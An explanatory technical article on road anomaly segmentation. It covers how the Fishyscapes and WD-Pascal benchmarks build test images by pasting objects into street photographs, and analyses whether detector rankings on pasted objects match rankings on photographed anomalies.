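# Synthetic and pasted anomalies as test data for road anomaly segmentation

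## What is road anomaly segmentation, and why test it on artificial objects?

Road anomaly segmentation is the task of marking, pixel by pixel, the objects in a road scene that belong to none of the classes in a vision model's training data. It builds on semantic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns every pixel of an image to one of a list of classes fixed before training. For street scenes, the list usually comes from Cityscapes, a set of photographs of European streets with a label on nearly every pixel. The list has 19 classes, eight for people and vehicles, such as person, car and bicycle, and eleven for the surroundings, such as road, building, traffic sign and sky, but none for mattresses or cows.

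Cameras rarely capture such objects on the road, so researchers often make test images by pasting a cut-out object into a street photograph, placing a 3D model in a driving simulator, or adding the object with an image generator. These tests are useful only if a detector that does well on artificial objects also does well on real ones.

Finding unknown objects takes a separate detector because a segmentation network can only assign pixels to the classes it knows. For each pixel, it computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the 19 logits into probabilities that add up to one. The pixels of an unknown object therefore go to whichever known class has the highest probability, and that probability can be very high. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a public test of anomaly detectors for urban driving,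 opens with an example in which DeepLab-v3+, a leading segmentation network of the time, labels a tiger as a person with high confidence. The journal version (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2021) shows an unfamiliar object labeled as street sign and road. This second mistake is arguably worse, because a car may well brake for a tiger it labels as a person but has no reason to brake for road.

An anomaly, or outlier, is an object outside the classes a model was trained on, and everything within those classes is an inlier. An unusual appearance alone does not make an object an anomaly. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a later benchmark built from photographs, point out that a car in a novel colour is still a car. They also concede that class boundaries can be fuzzy, with rickshaws as one example. Both benchmarks mark doubtful regions as "void" and leave them out of the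 scoring.

### From class labels to an anomaly score

A detector gives every pixel an anomaly score, which is higher where an anomaly is more likely. The user sets a threshold and treats pixels that score above it as anomalous. Detection methods differ in how they compute the score.

The simplest anomaly score is based on softmax confidence and rises as the probability of the most likely class falls. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed MaxLogit as a better baseline. MaxLogit skips the softmax step and uses the negative of the largest logit as the score. Subtracting the same amount from all 19 logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the MaxLogit score. A pixel with weak evidence for every class can therefore get a low anomaly score from softmax confidence and a high one from MaxLogit.

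Monte Carlo dropout runs the image through the network several times with random units switched off and scores each pixel by how much the runs disagree. Dirichlet networks predict a distribution over class probabilities and are trained to make it sharp on known classes and flat on example outliers. Embedding density methods give a pixel a high score when its embedding (the network's internal feature vector) is in a region with few training embeddings. In image resynthesis, a generative network redraws the photograph from the predicted labels, and a second network marks where the result differs from the original. The remaining family trains the detector on auxiliary outlier data, which are images of other objects used as examples of anomalies.

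The families overlap. Dirichlet networks need outlier examples too, and SynBoost, a method that recurs in the benchmark tables, combines resynthesis with softmax-based uncertainty and also trains on outlier data. The survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) therefore records whether each camera method needs anomalous data in training and whether the segmentation network needs retraining. In the 2021 tests by Blum and colleagues, the special training losses of some methods lowered segmentation accuracy by up to 10%, and methods that add processing after the network's forward pass took up to a hundred times as long per image.

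### Measuring a detector

Take an invented image with 1,000 evaluated pixels, of which 20 belong to a crate on the road and 980 are inliers. The base rate, the share of evaluated pixels that are anomalous, is 2%. Suppose a detector hands out only four different scores. Lowering the threshold step by step gives these running totals:

| Threshold | Crate pixels flagged | Inlier pixels flagged | Precision | Recall |
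|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 19 | 76 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 980 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are crate, and recall is the share of the crate's pixels that the detector flags. Average precision (AP, called AUPR or AuPRC in some papers) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and higher is better. In this example, AP is the sum of four terms, each the gain in recall times the precision at that step: 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.666, or 66.6%.

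FPR95 is the share of inlier pixels wrongly flagged at the threshold where 95% of the anomaly pixels are flagged, so lower is better. In the example, that threshold is 0.4 and FPR95 is 76/980, about 7.8%.

If a crate covers 2% of the pixels, a detector that scores pixels at random has an AP of about 2%, because about 2% of the pixels it flags at any threshold belong to the crate. Its FPR95 is about 95%. The AP of random scores therefore depends on the share of anomalous pixels in the test set. Blum and colleagues report 2.5% on their main set of pasted objects and 0.3% on their photographed set.

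Benchmarks for this task use AP as their main metric because anomalous pixels are so few. A common alternative, the ROC curve, plots recall against the false positive rate. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) showed that people easily misread ROC curves when negatives far outnumber positives. In the crate image, for example, four out of five flagged pixels are false alarms at a threshold where the false positive rate is only 7.8%.

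FPR95 is a point on the same ROC curve, so the caution applies to it too. Chan and colleagues count 0.23% of pixels in the photographed validation images of Fishyscapes as anomalous and 81.13% as inliers, and the rest are void. An FPR95 of 1% on such images would mean about three and a half wrongly flagged pixels for every anomalous one.

Papers compute their scores differently, which matters when comparing their results. Hendrycks and colleagues compute the metrics on each image and average the results, because the pixels would not all fit in memory, whereas Chan and colleagues apply one threshold across the whole set. Counting pixels also gives large objects more weight than small ones, so Chan and colleagues add a second score that counts connected regions regardless of size.

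### Three routes to new test images

Blum and colleagues argue that a fixed public set of labelled photographs of strange objects on roads cannot remain a good test of a detector for long. If the street images A and the anomalies B are both known, nobody can tell whether a method separates A from everything else or has only learned to separate A from B. Even with hidden labels, the methods that score best on a fixed set may over time just be those that suit its particular objects. They wanted a test whose objects keep changing, and they list three ways to get one.

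Photographing and annotating new scenes keeps the images realistic, but a person has to label each scene pixel by pixel, and Blum and colleagues judged this too expensive to repeat several times a year. The anomalies also tend to be less varied. Chan and colleagues count only seven different anomalies in the photographed validation images of Fishyscapes.

The second route is to render new objects in simulation. Because the software draws the object and the street together, the object stands on the ground and the light falls on both from the same side. The software also generates the labels. But textured 3D models are much harder to find than photographs, and the whole street is computer graphics, which looks very different from what a car's camera records. Hendrycks and colleagues built the StreetHazards dataset this way in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

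Fishyscapes took the third approach, blending photographed objects into street photographs that already have labels. Pictures of objects are plentiful on the internet, the street is real, and the outline of the cut-out supplies the new label. The objects fit the scene less well, though, because matching the shadows and lighting properly takes a 3D model of the object, which a cut-out lacks. Blum and colleagues only adjusted the image, for example by shifting brightness and colour.

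Hendrycks and colleagues think pasted objects are easy to find because of cues that real objects would not have, such as edge effects, mismatched orientation and wrong lighting. Blum and colleagues respond that it is still debated whether rendering engines or blending techniques produce more realistic images. A rendered anomaly matches its surroundings but the image is not a photograph, while pasting combines photographs that do not match. It is hard to tell by looking at the images which defect does more damage to a test. Generated anomalies, which an image-generating model paints into a photograph, came later and are an attempt to avoid both defects.

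*Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 datasets that were public by February 2023. Only four contain artificial anomalies, two pasted and two rendered. The other twelve consist of photographs. Some of these leave a familiar class, such as trains or bicycles, out of the training images and treat it as anomalous in the test images. This saves the labelling, but the anomalies are ordinary traffic.

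From the start, Blum and colleagues paired their pasted images with photographs. In the 2019 version they explain that comparing the two can expose methods that detect the image editing and miss the anomaly. Their photographed set, Fishyscapes Lost and Found, has 275 test images of mostly small objects on residential streets, industrial roads and car parks. They relabelled images from an older collection of road hazards, recorded with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. They also dropped the scenes in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, since Cityscapes has classes for both.

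The other photographed set used for comparison is RoadAnomaly21, part of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Chan and colleagues collected its 100 images from the web, each showing a different scene. The images contain 26 types of anomaly, such as animals and unknown vehicles, and the anomalies cover from 0.5% to 40% of an image.

### Comparing rankings

Scores on an artificial set and a photographed set will almost never match, if only because their base rates differ. This doesn't have to matter to an engineer choosing one detector, as long as both sets rank the detectors in the same order. If AP on pasted objects is 40 points too high for every method, the engineer can still choose the best one without a single photographed anomaly.

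Spearman's rank correlation measures how well it does. Rank the n methods on each test set, take for each method the difference d between its two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The formula holds when there are no ties. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0.

Suppose five methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on pasted objects and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on photographs. The squared rank differences sum to 4, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Five methods can be ordered in 120 ways, and eight of those give 0.8 or more, so even a correlation this high would occur by chance about one time in fifteen if the two rankings were unrelated. Tables with only a few methods are common in this field, and a correlation computed from one deserves some suspicion.

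The ranking of methods can also depend on the metric. In Blum and colleagues' 2019 results on the photographed Fishyscapes images, the Dirichlet network has the best AP of all the methods, 34.3%, but its false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is 47.4%, the worst apart from random guessing.

Spearman's ρ also doesn't distinguish the top of the table from the bottom. If the detector that ranks first on pasted objects drops to last on photographs while the other four keep their order, Σd² is 20 and ρ is 0. If it stays first while the other four reverse their order, Σd² and ρ are the same. An engineer who chose that detector for its results on pasted objects would have the worst of the five on photographs in the first case and the best in the second.

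## How were the pasted-object test sets made?

Fishyscapes includes two collections of pasted objects. Fishyscapes Static is a fixed set with objects from an existing image collection, and Fishyscapes Web is a series of sets, each with new objects from the internet. Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, built another set, WD-Pascal, by pasting animals into more varied street scenes. The three collections differ in their street scenes, their objects, where the objects are placed, and how much work went into hiding the seams around the objects.

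### Fishyscapes Static

The streets in Static are the validation images of Cityscapes, which developers use to check a model and normally keep out of its training. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 500 of them, each 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. They come from the same source as the detector's training images, so unfamiliar scenery is unlikely to cause false alarms. Blum and colleagues add that the scenes vary little, which helps ensure that none already contains any of the pasted objects.

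Some unfamiliar things appear in Cityscapes photographs. They fall under the dataset's void label, which includes movable rubbish bins, bags, wheelchairs, animals, mountains and the backs of signs. If void pixels counted towards the score, a detector could lose points for flagging a real wheelchair on the pavement. But excluding them also removes the only unfamiliar objects in these images that were photographed in place.

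The pasted objects come from Pascal VOC, a general collection of photographs with labelled object outlines. Blum and colleagues use twelve of its classes, none of which is in Cityscapes: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and television. They leave out objects cut off by the edge of the original photograph and objects too small to see.

Blum and colleagues then choose the object's size and position at random. They exclude only the ego-vehicle, the car that carries the camera and is partly visible in the picture. Mammals are more likely to be placed in the lower half of the image, and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. The team set no further limits because they wanted every pixel outside the ego-vehicle to have a comparable chance of being anomalous.

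Placing objects at random positions makes the test cover the whole image, so a detector can't do well just by flagging whatever stands out from the road. The original labels of the Lost and Found recordings, the source of the photographed Fishyscapes set, marked only the hazards and a rough outline of the road. Blum and colleagues point out that hazards and road differ so much in texture that separating them is easier than giving sensible scores to buildings. Some of the resulting scenes are unrealistic. A sheep can appear in front of an upstairs window, and a cat can be bigger than the van next to it because an object's size doesn't depend on its distance from the camera.

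After placing the object, Blum and colleagues adjusted it to look more like the rest of the image, using steps adapted from earlier work on adding virtual objects to street photographs. They left out the steps for shadows and lighting, so a pasted cow casts no shadow on the road and may be lit from the left in a street lit from the right. Pasted objects are also always in front, so a parked car never partly hides a pasted dog.

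The last step is meant to prevent cheating. Anyone can download the original Cityscapes images, so a team could subtract the original from the test image and find the pasted object without detecting anything. Blum and colleagues therefore add synthetic fog to some of the images at random, which changes the street pixels so that the subtraction no longer isolates the object. The fog also makes the task harder for honest teams. Blum and colleagues describe adding it only to the inlier pixels. Taken literally, this would leave a pasted cow clear in a foggy street, which no camera could record. The subtraction would also seem to still work on images without fog.

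The hidden test set has 1,000 images, with about 45 million anomalous pixels and 1.8 billion inlier pixels. Each image averages roughly 45,000 anomalous pixels, as many as in a square 210 pixels wide, so a typical pasted object is easy to see. The set has twice as many images as the Cityscapes validation set, so many streets must appear more than once with different objects, and the images are less varied than their number suggests.

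### Thirty public images

Only 30 images of Static are public. Developers need some labelled examples to choose settings, such as which network layer to use. But with many examples, they could train a detector to recognize how the benchmark sizes, places and adjusts its objects. Blum and colleagues explain in the appendix of the 2019 version that they kept the public set small for this reason. They also used different Pascal objects in the public and hidden images, though both sets show the same streets in the background.

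The 30 public images are enough to compare settings but not to predict a score on the hidden images. An embedding density detector that Blum and colleagues built had an AP of 36.0% on the public images and 52.5% on the hidden ones. A small change to the input image raised these to 39.2% and 55.4%. The gain was about 3 points on both sets, but the AP was about 16 points lower on the public images. Blum and colleagues report that the ranking of methods was "mostly preserved" between the two sets, even though the AP values didn't always match.

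The test images are hidden, but the method for making them is known and both Cityscapes and Pascal VOC are public, so a team could produce thousands of similar images and train on them. When Blum and colleagues trained their own baselines with examples of outliers, they used void regions of Cityscapes and avoided Pascal VOC, since a developer isn't supposed to know what the anomalies will be. They can't make other teams do the same, but they require every team to declare whether it trained on outlier data, and they check the answer against the published paper.

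### Fishyscapes Web

Web replaces the Pascal objects with pictures recently uploaded to the internet. A script searches for images with a transparent background, using a list of keywords that changes over time, and discards the small ones. The objects in these images are already cut out, so nobody has to draw their outlines. The only manual step is removing unsuitable pictures, such as those with watermarks or decorative borders. The March 2019 version has 49 million anomalous pixels and 1.8 billion inlier pixels, so its base rate is close to that of Static.

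Teams submit their detector as an executable program, and Blum and colleagues run it on their own machines, which keeps the test images hidden from the teams. Blum and colleagues can also rerun an old program on each new version of Web. This tests it on pictures that didn't exist when the team finished its work, which is impossible with a fixed test set, even a hidden one.

In the journal version, Blum and colleagues score a method only on versions of Web whose object pictures appeared online after the team submitted it, so none of those pictures can have been in the method's training data. The benchmark opened to submissions in August 2019, so this rule leaves outside teams without scores for the March and June 2019 versions. Comparing all methods on the same images requires the fixed sets.

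A new picture doesn't have to show a new kind of object. A chair in a photo uploaded in 2020 is hardly unexpected for a detector trained on thousands of chairs. The keywords mostly determine how unexpected the objects in Web are. The design also needs regular work from its makers. In 2019 they planned a new version every three months, but the journal version of the paper reports results for only five: March, June and September 2019, January 2020 and October 2020.

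### Blending, before and after June 2019

Pictures from the web vary much more in colour than those in Pascal VOC, so Blum and colleagues extended the procedure in June 2019 to fit them into the street scenes.

| Step | Purpose | In use from |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth the border of the cut-out | Avoid a hard edge | March 2019 |
| Shift the object's brightness towards that of the pixels it covers | Match the exposure of the street image | March 2019 |
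| Add colour noise | Imitate the grain of a camera sensor | March 2019 |
| Adapt colours with the street image's colour histogram | Match the mostly grey Cityscapes images | June 2019 |
| Radial motion blur | Imitate the smear from the car's own movement | June 2019 |
| Depth blur | Imitate the softness of objects at some distances | June 2019 |
| Glow | Imitate overexposed areas | June 2019 |

The first step works with a transparency value α for each pixel of the object, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). The blended pixel is

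α × object + (1 − α) × street.

In a cut-out with a hard edge, α jumps from 1 to 0 between neighbouring pixels. Smoothing makes α fall gradually, so the border pixels mix object and street. Blum and colleagues skip the smoothing if the picture already has such a gradient.

All seven steps work on the flat image, and several rely on a rough guess about the scene. The brightness step is based on the assumption that an object should be about as bright as whatever it covers, so a sofa pasted over a dark doorway turns darker, although a real sofa in the sun in front of that doorway would not. Depth blur depends on the object's position in the image, which approximates distance reasonably well when the object is on the road but poorly when it floats above the roofs.

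Blum and colleagues use the colour histogram, which counts how often each colour value occurs in an image, to move the object's colours towards those of the street. (The March version had a different colour step.) The adjustment hides that the object's picture came from another camera. But real objects don't take on the colours of their surroundings. An orange mattress on a grey road stays orange, and its colour is a fair reason for a detector to notice it. Adapting the colours may therefore also remove part of what makes the object stand out. Blum and colleagues note that the colour change is the easiest to see but regard the blurs and the glow as important improvements too.

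They also apply each blending update to Static's public images so that teams can see its effect. As a result, several versions of these images exist. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.fishyscapes*, part of a Python library for detecting unfamiliar inputs, offers three: unblended, "slightly blended" and "well blended". Two papers that report AP on the Fishyscapes validation images may therefore have used different pictures, and a reader should check the version before comparing their results.

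### Ordinary objects, pasted too

Better blending weakens the traces of editing, but nobody can be sure that it removes them all. Until January 2020, every pasted object in Web was an anomaly, so a detector that only recognised pasting could get a perfect score. Blum and colleagues then began to paste ordinary objects as well. These blended inliers are cars, people, trucks, buses, trains and bikes cut from the Cityscapes training images. Each street gets either an anomaly or a blended inlier, chosen at random.

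In a hypothetical test with two images, one has a pasted dog and the other a pasted car of the same size. A detector that reacts only to pasting gives both objects the same high score and everything else a low one. Flagging the dog therefore means flagging the car too, so half of the flagged pixels are false alarms and the detector's AP is 50%. Without the car, its AP would be 100%. A detector that flags the dog but recognises the car as a car has an AP of 100% with or without the car.

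Blum and colleagues process the blended inliers much like the anomalies but skip two steps. They don't place them at random, since a car in the sky would itself be strange, and they don't adapt the histogram, because the car already has Cityscapes colours. A detector that reacts to soft borders or artificial blur would therefore flag the car and score lower, but one that reacts to traces of the colour step could still tell the dog from the car without recognising either.

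The blended inliers are also easy because they come from the training images of Cityscapes. A network trained on Cityscapes has seen these very cars before, so it is more likely to accept them as familiar than new cars pasted in the same way. Blum and colleagues removed by hand any car or person that something else partly hid in the original photograph. They describe no such check for the Pascal objects, and dropped only those cut off by the edge of the picture.

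Adding blended inliers also lowers the share of anomalous pixels, because some images no longer contain an anomaly. A lower AP from January 2020 on could therefore mean that a detector had been reacting to signs of pasting, or only that anomalous pixels had become rarer.

### WD-Pascal

Bevandić and colleagues made WD-Pascal to choose between variants of their own detector. They wanted to enter the benchmark of WildDash, a collection of driving images from around the world that deliberately includes difficulties such as a dirty windscreen, lens distortion and overexposure. The WildDash test included whole images that were out of place but, by their account, no unfamiliar objects within ordinary street scenes. So they pasted an animal from Pascal VOC 2007 into each WildDash validation image at a random position. They used only animals that cover at least 1% of the image.

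WD-Pascal's method is much simpler than that of Fishyscapes. Bevandić and colleagues describe no adjustment of brightness, colour or blur, and the objects are all animals. But the streets are varied, so the set tests whether a detector can still find a cow with an unusual camera, in bad light or in another country, whereas the streets in Static are much like those the detector was trained on.

This variety makes the results harder to interpret. Training the same detector design on the ordinary street scenes of Cityscapes gave an AP of 13.85% on WD-Pascal, while training it on Mapillary Vistas, a more varied collection of street photographs, gave 46.83%. The detector trained on Cityscapes failed because it treated practically every WildDash pixel as an outlier. Even the detectors trained on Vistas treated the strangest street images as outliers, just like the animals, and Bevandić and colleagues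 conclude that a high AP on this set would be very hard to reach. A low AP on WD-Pascal can therefore mean that a detector misses animals or that it raises alarms at unfamiliar streets, and the AP alone isn't enough to determine which.

Bevandić and colleagues' training images also resemble the test images. As auxiliary outlier data they use ImageNet, a very large collection of general photographs. They shrink each ImageNet picture to 5% of the size of a street image and paste it at a random position. Pasting raised the detector's AP on WD-Pascal from 2.94% to 45.96%. They attribute the gain to the borders, arguing that a model can't find the border between an outlier and the street if it has never seen one in training. That is plausible, but the detector may instead have learned to spot pasted patches. Blended inliers would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but WD-Pascal has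 none.

The 1% minimum also leaves out small animals, which are probably harder to detect. In a Cityscapes-sized image, 1% is about 21,000 pixels, or a square 145 pixels wide. A bird on the road some distance ahead is far smaller. Bevandić and colleagues show failures from the WildDash test that include photographs of real animals on roads, some of them birds, which neither of their two best detectors marked accurately. These few images were picked to illustrate mistakes, so they don't give a failure rate, but a test set with only large pasted animals could not have revealed such failures.

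## Did the methods that won on pasted objects also win on photographed ones?

Usually they didn't, although the two rankings were fairly similar overall. Fishyscapes scores the same detectors on Static, its fixed set of pasted objects, and on Lost and Found, its set of photographed ones. Three published tables give scores on the hidden test images for nine to fourteen detectors each, and the rank correlation between AP on the two sets is 0.45 to 0.66. In each table, the detector with the highest AP on Static is 12 to 30 points below the highest AP on Lost and Found.

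The rank correlation can be decent even when the loss is large, because it includes the ranks of detectors too weak to use and ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

### Eleven detectors in 2019

In the 2019 version of their paper, Blum and colleagues tested eleven variants of six kinds of detector, all built on DeepLab-v3+. Two variants use the softmax output, either its highest probability or its entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Two learn from the void regions of Cityscapes, one by training for maximum entropy there and the other by treating void as an extra class. Bayesian DeepLab is the Monte Carlo dropout method, and Dirichlet DeepLab is the Dirichlet network.

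The other five use embeddings. Two compare a pixel's embedding with its nearest neighbours (kNN) among the training embeddings. Three use a learned model of embedding density and score each pixel by its negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is high for improbable embeddings. They use the NLL from a single layer of the network, a weighted average over several layers (logistic regression), or the lowest NLL of any layer (minimum NLL). The minimum NLL is high only if a pixel's embedding is improbable in every layer.

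| Detector | AP on Static | Rank | AP on Lost and Found | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density, minimum NLL | 62.1 | 1 | 4.3 | 5 | 16 |
| Embedding density, logistic regression | 57.2 | 2 | 4.7 | 4 | 4 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 48.7 | 3 | 9.8 | 3 | 0 |
| Void classifier | 45.0 | 4 | 10.3 | 2 | 4 |
| kNN, density | 44.0 | 5 | 3.5 | 6 | 1 |
| Embedding density, single layer | 40.9 | 6 | 3.0 | 7 | 1 |
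| Dirichlet DeepLab | 31.3 | 7 | 34.3 | 1 | 36 |
| Void training, maximum entropy | 27.5 | 8 | 1.7 | 10 | 4 |
| kNN, relative class density | 15.8 | 9 | 0.8 | 11 | 4 |
| Softmax entropy | 15.4 | 10 | 2.9 | 8 | 4 |
| Softmax maximum probability | 12.9 | 11 | 1.8 | 9 | 4 |

The squared rank differences sum to 78, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 78) / (11 × 120) = 1 − 468/1320 ≈ 0.65.

If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation this high would occur only about one time in fifty. A detector's rank on Static therefore helps predict its rank on Lost and Found, but mostly for the bad detectors. The four lowest on Static are also the four lowest on Lost and Found. Among the other seven, the correlation is −0.11, so Static doesn't help an engineer choose among the detectors they might consider.

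The correlation of 0.65 is also imprecise and depends on which detectors are included. With eleven detectors, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.9. Dirichlet DeepLab alone contributes 36 of the 78 in the sum of squared rank differences, and without it the correlation rises to 0.78. The detectors also overlap a good deal, since three of them share one density model. Keeping only the best detector of each of the six kinds lowers the correlation to 0.2.

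The minimum-NLL detector has the highest AP on Static, at 62.1%, but ranks fifth on Lost and Found with 4.3%. Dirichlet DeepLab, which ranks seventh on Static, is the best on Lost and Found with 34.3%. Choosing the Static winner therefore gives an AP on Lost and Found 30 points below the best. Picking one of the eleven methods at random would give 7.0% on average, which is higher than 4.3% only because Dirichlet DeepLab raises the average.

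An engineer might still not want Dirichlet DeepLab, because its special training lowered segmentation accuracy on Cityscapes from 80.3% to 70.5% (mean intersection over union, the usual measure of overlap between predicted and true regions). Blum and colleagues also found that the training was often unstable. Seven of the variants leave the segmentation network unchanged. Among those, the winner on Static is only 0.4 points behind the best on Lost and Found, but the choice hardly matters because even the best has an AP of only 4.7% there.

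The result also depends on the metric. Only ten variants can be ranked by FPR95, because relative class density never flagged 95% of the anomalous pixels. The correlation is 0.53, lower than for AP, but the winner on Static comes much closer to the best result on Lost and Found. The logistic regression variant has the lowest FPR95 on Static, 13.4%, and 24.4% on Lost and Found, where the void classifier is best with 22.1%.

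The way the detectors were tuned partly explains that good result. In the journal version, Blum and colleagues write that they used the public Lost and Found images to fit the layer weights of the logistic regression and to choose the layer for the kNN detectors. These detectors had therefore been adjusted to photographed anomalies before anyone ranked them on pasted ones, and a developer with only pasted objects could not have built quite the same detectors. The minimum-NLL variant, which needs no such weights, has an FPR95 of 17.4% on Static and 47.2% on Lost and Found, about as bad as Dirichlet DeepLab.

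### Later submissions

Outside teams later submitted several much stronger detectors to Fishyscapes. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* (Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues, 2021) lists nine detectors with scores on both hidden sets. The paper's own detector, NFlowJS, also trains on pasted patches, but a generative model makes the patches, so the detector needs no collection of outlier images.

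The outlier head is the detector by Bevandić and colleagues that learned from pasted ImageNet pictures. It adds a second output to the segmentation network to predict directly whether a pixel is an outlier. SML (standardized max logits) is a version of MaxLogit that evens out differences between the classes.

| Detector | Real outlier data in training | AP on Static | Rank | AP on Lost and Found | Rank |
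|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier head | yes | 96.8 | 1 | 31.3 | 5 |
| SynBoost | yes | 72.6 | 2 | 43.2 | 1 |
| Embedding density, minimum NLL | no | 62.1 | 3 | 4.3 | 8 |
| NFlowJS | no | 52.1 | 4.5 | 39.4 | 2 |
| SML | no | 52.1 | 4.5 | 31.7 | 4 |
| Void classifier | yes | 45.0 | 6 | 10.3 | 6 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | yes | 31.3 | 7 | 34.3 | 3 |
| Image resynthesis | no | 29.6 | 8 | 5.7 | 7 |
| Softmax maximum probability | no | 12.9 | 9 | 1.8 | 9 |

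The squared rank differences sum to 65.5 and ρ is 0.45, lower than in 2019. (The table prints the SML scores one column too far to the right, which is corrected here.) The method that won on Static again did not win on photographs. The outlier head is almost perfect on Static but fifth on Lost and Found, 11.9 points behind SynBoost.

The outlier head's false alarm rate differs between the two datasets even more than its AP does. At 95% recall, it wrongly flags 0.3% of inlier pixels on Static and 19% on Lost and Found. The Static rate might be good enough for a car, but at the Lost and Found rate, the head would label about a fifth of an ordinary street as unknown objects.

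The best detector trained on real outlier data leads the best one trained without it by 34.7 points on Static, but by only 3.8 points on Lost and Found. On the photographs, NFlowJS comes close to the best detector without using any real outlier data, but a team that had only Static would conclude that collecting outlier images is the most important thing it could do.

*Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) introduced PEBAL, a detector that learns to abstain from choosing a class for unfamiliar pixels. It was trained on Cityscapes scenes with objects pasted in from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The paper's copy of the leaderboard has 14 entries, making this the largest of these comparisons. The squared differences between the entries' ranks on Static and on Lost and Found sum to 156, so ρ is 1 − 936/2730,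 or 0.66. PEBAL is second on Static with 92.4% and first on Lost and Found with 44.2%. The Static winner is still the outlier head, which scores 12.9 points lower than PEBAL on Lost and Found.

The three best detectors on the photographed objects in Lost and Found are PEBAL, *DenseHybrid* (2022) and SynBoost, in that order, and their scores are very close. DenseHybrid, which combines two anomaly scores and also trains on pasted objects, reached 43.9%, 0.3 points behind PEBAL. On the pasted objects in Static, PEBAL leads both by 20 points.

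The outlier head also wins on Fishyscapes Web, which uses new objects from the internet. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021), which introduced SynBoost, compares seven detectors on the October 2020 version of Web. The outlier head scores 64.0% and SynBoost 61.3%. Across these seven detectors, the ranking on Lost and Found correlates at 0.71 with the ranking on Web and at 0.57 with the ranking on Static. The higher correlation for Web may reflect its better blending, but with only seven detectors the difference is too small to rely on.

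Di Biase and colleagues note the same pattern. Dirichlet DeepLab does well only on photographs, and the outlier head has a high AP on both pasted sets but generalizes poorly to Lost and Found. They present SynBoost's consistent ranking across datasets as its advantage. This reading is sensible, since no single column of the table shows that consistency.

### Errors in copied tables

Anyone who repeats these calculations should check the published numbers for errors. *DenseHybrid* lists Dirichlet DeepLab's AP on Static as 84.6%, but that is its FPR95, and the correct AP is 31.3%. Correcting the misprint lowers the correlation between results on pasted and photographed objects from 0.71 to 0.55 across the ten detectors in that table.

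Di Biase and colleagues report only the best variant of each method on each test set. Their row for embedding density therefore combines the scores of two detectors, 4.7% on Lost and Found from the logistic regression variant and 62.1% on Static from the minimum-NLL variant.

Websites that collect results can also mix scores from different sets of images. HyperAI's *Anomaly Detection On Fishyscapes L F* lists SML's score on the 100 public images, 36.55%, next to hidden-test scores such as the void classifier's 10.29%. SML scores 31.05% on the hidden images, according to the PEBAL paper's leaderboard.

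Papers With Code 2's *Anomaly Detection on Fishyscapes L&F* lists cDNP, a nearest-neighbour detector from 2022, at 62.2%, and a version with outlier data at 69.8%. The list covers only Lost and Found, so these scores can't be compared with results on Static. NFlowJS scores 69.4% when trained with two further sets of street photographs and 39.4% when trained on Cityscapes alone. On Lost and Found, the street images used in training can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

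### Comparisons on the same network

Leaderboard entries differ in their segmentation networks as well as their detection methods. NFlowJS, for example, uses a smaller network than DenseHybrid. When Grcić and colleagues applied their method to a widely used DeepLab-v3+ model, its AP rose from 39.4% to 43.7% on Lost and Found and from 52.1% to 54.7% on Static. Rankings may therefore partly reflect the choice of network.

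The PEBAL paper also compares detectors that share one network, though only on the public images, 30 for Static and 100 for Lost and Found. The correlation between the two sets is 0.65 for the ten detectors that use WideResNet38, a large network, and 0.93 for the nine that use ResNet101.

The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a pixel's features are from those of the known classes, accounts for much of the difference. It appears only in the WideResNet38 table, where it is third on Lost and Found with 56.6% and eighth on Static with 27.4%. Without it, the correlation in that table is 0.82. Dirichlet DeepLab had the same effect in the 2019 table. In both cases, a team relying on the ranking on pasted objects would have rejected a detector that was among the best on photographs.

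There are reasons to discount even the 0.93 correlation. Four of the nine detectors apply different formulas to the same logits: softmax probability, entropy, MaxLogit and an energy score that sums over all the logits. They rank near the bottom in the same order on both sets, which raises the correlation but adds little evidence. PEBAL's final model was also chosen by its results on these public images, which favours it on both sets.

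The PEBAL paper includes a third set, Road Anomaly, 60 photographs from the internet with animals, rocks, cones and other obstacles. It allows a comparison that the leaderboard lacks, between two photographed sets. For the nine detectors with WideResNet38 scores on all three sets, the correlations are:

| Pair of test sets | ρ, WideResNet38 | ρ, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| Static and Lost and Found | 0.70 | 0.93 |
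| Static and Road Anomaly | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Lost and Found and Road Anomaly | 0.58 | 0.90 |

With WideResNet38, the ranking of methods on pasted objects is closer to the ranking on each photographed set than the two photographed rankings are to each other. This is again due to the Mahalanobis detector, which ranks third on Lost and Found and last on Road Anomaly. The ResNet101 results don't include this detector, and there the three rankings agree about equally well.

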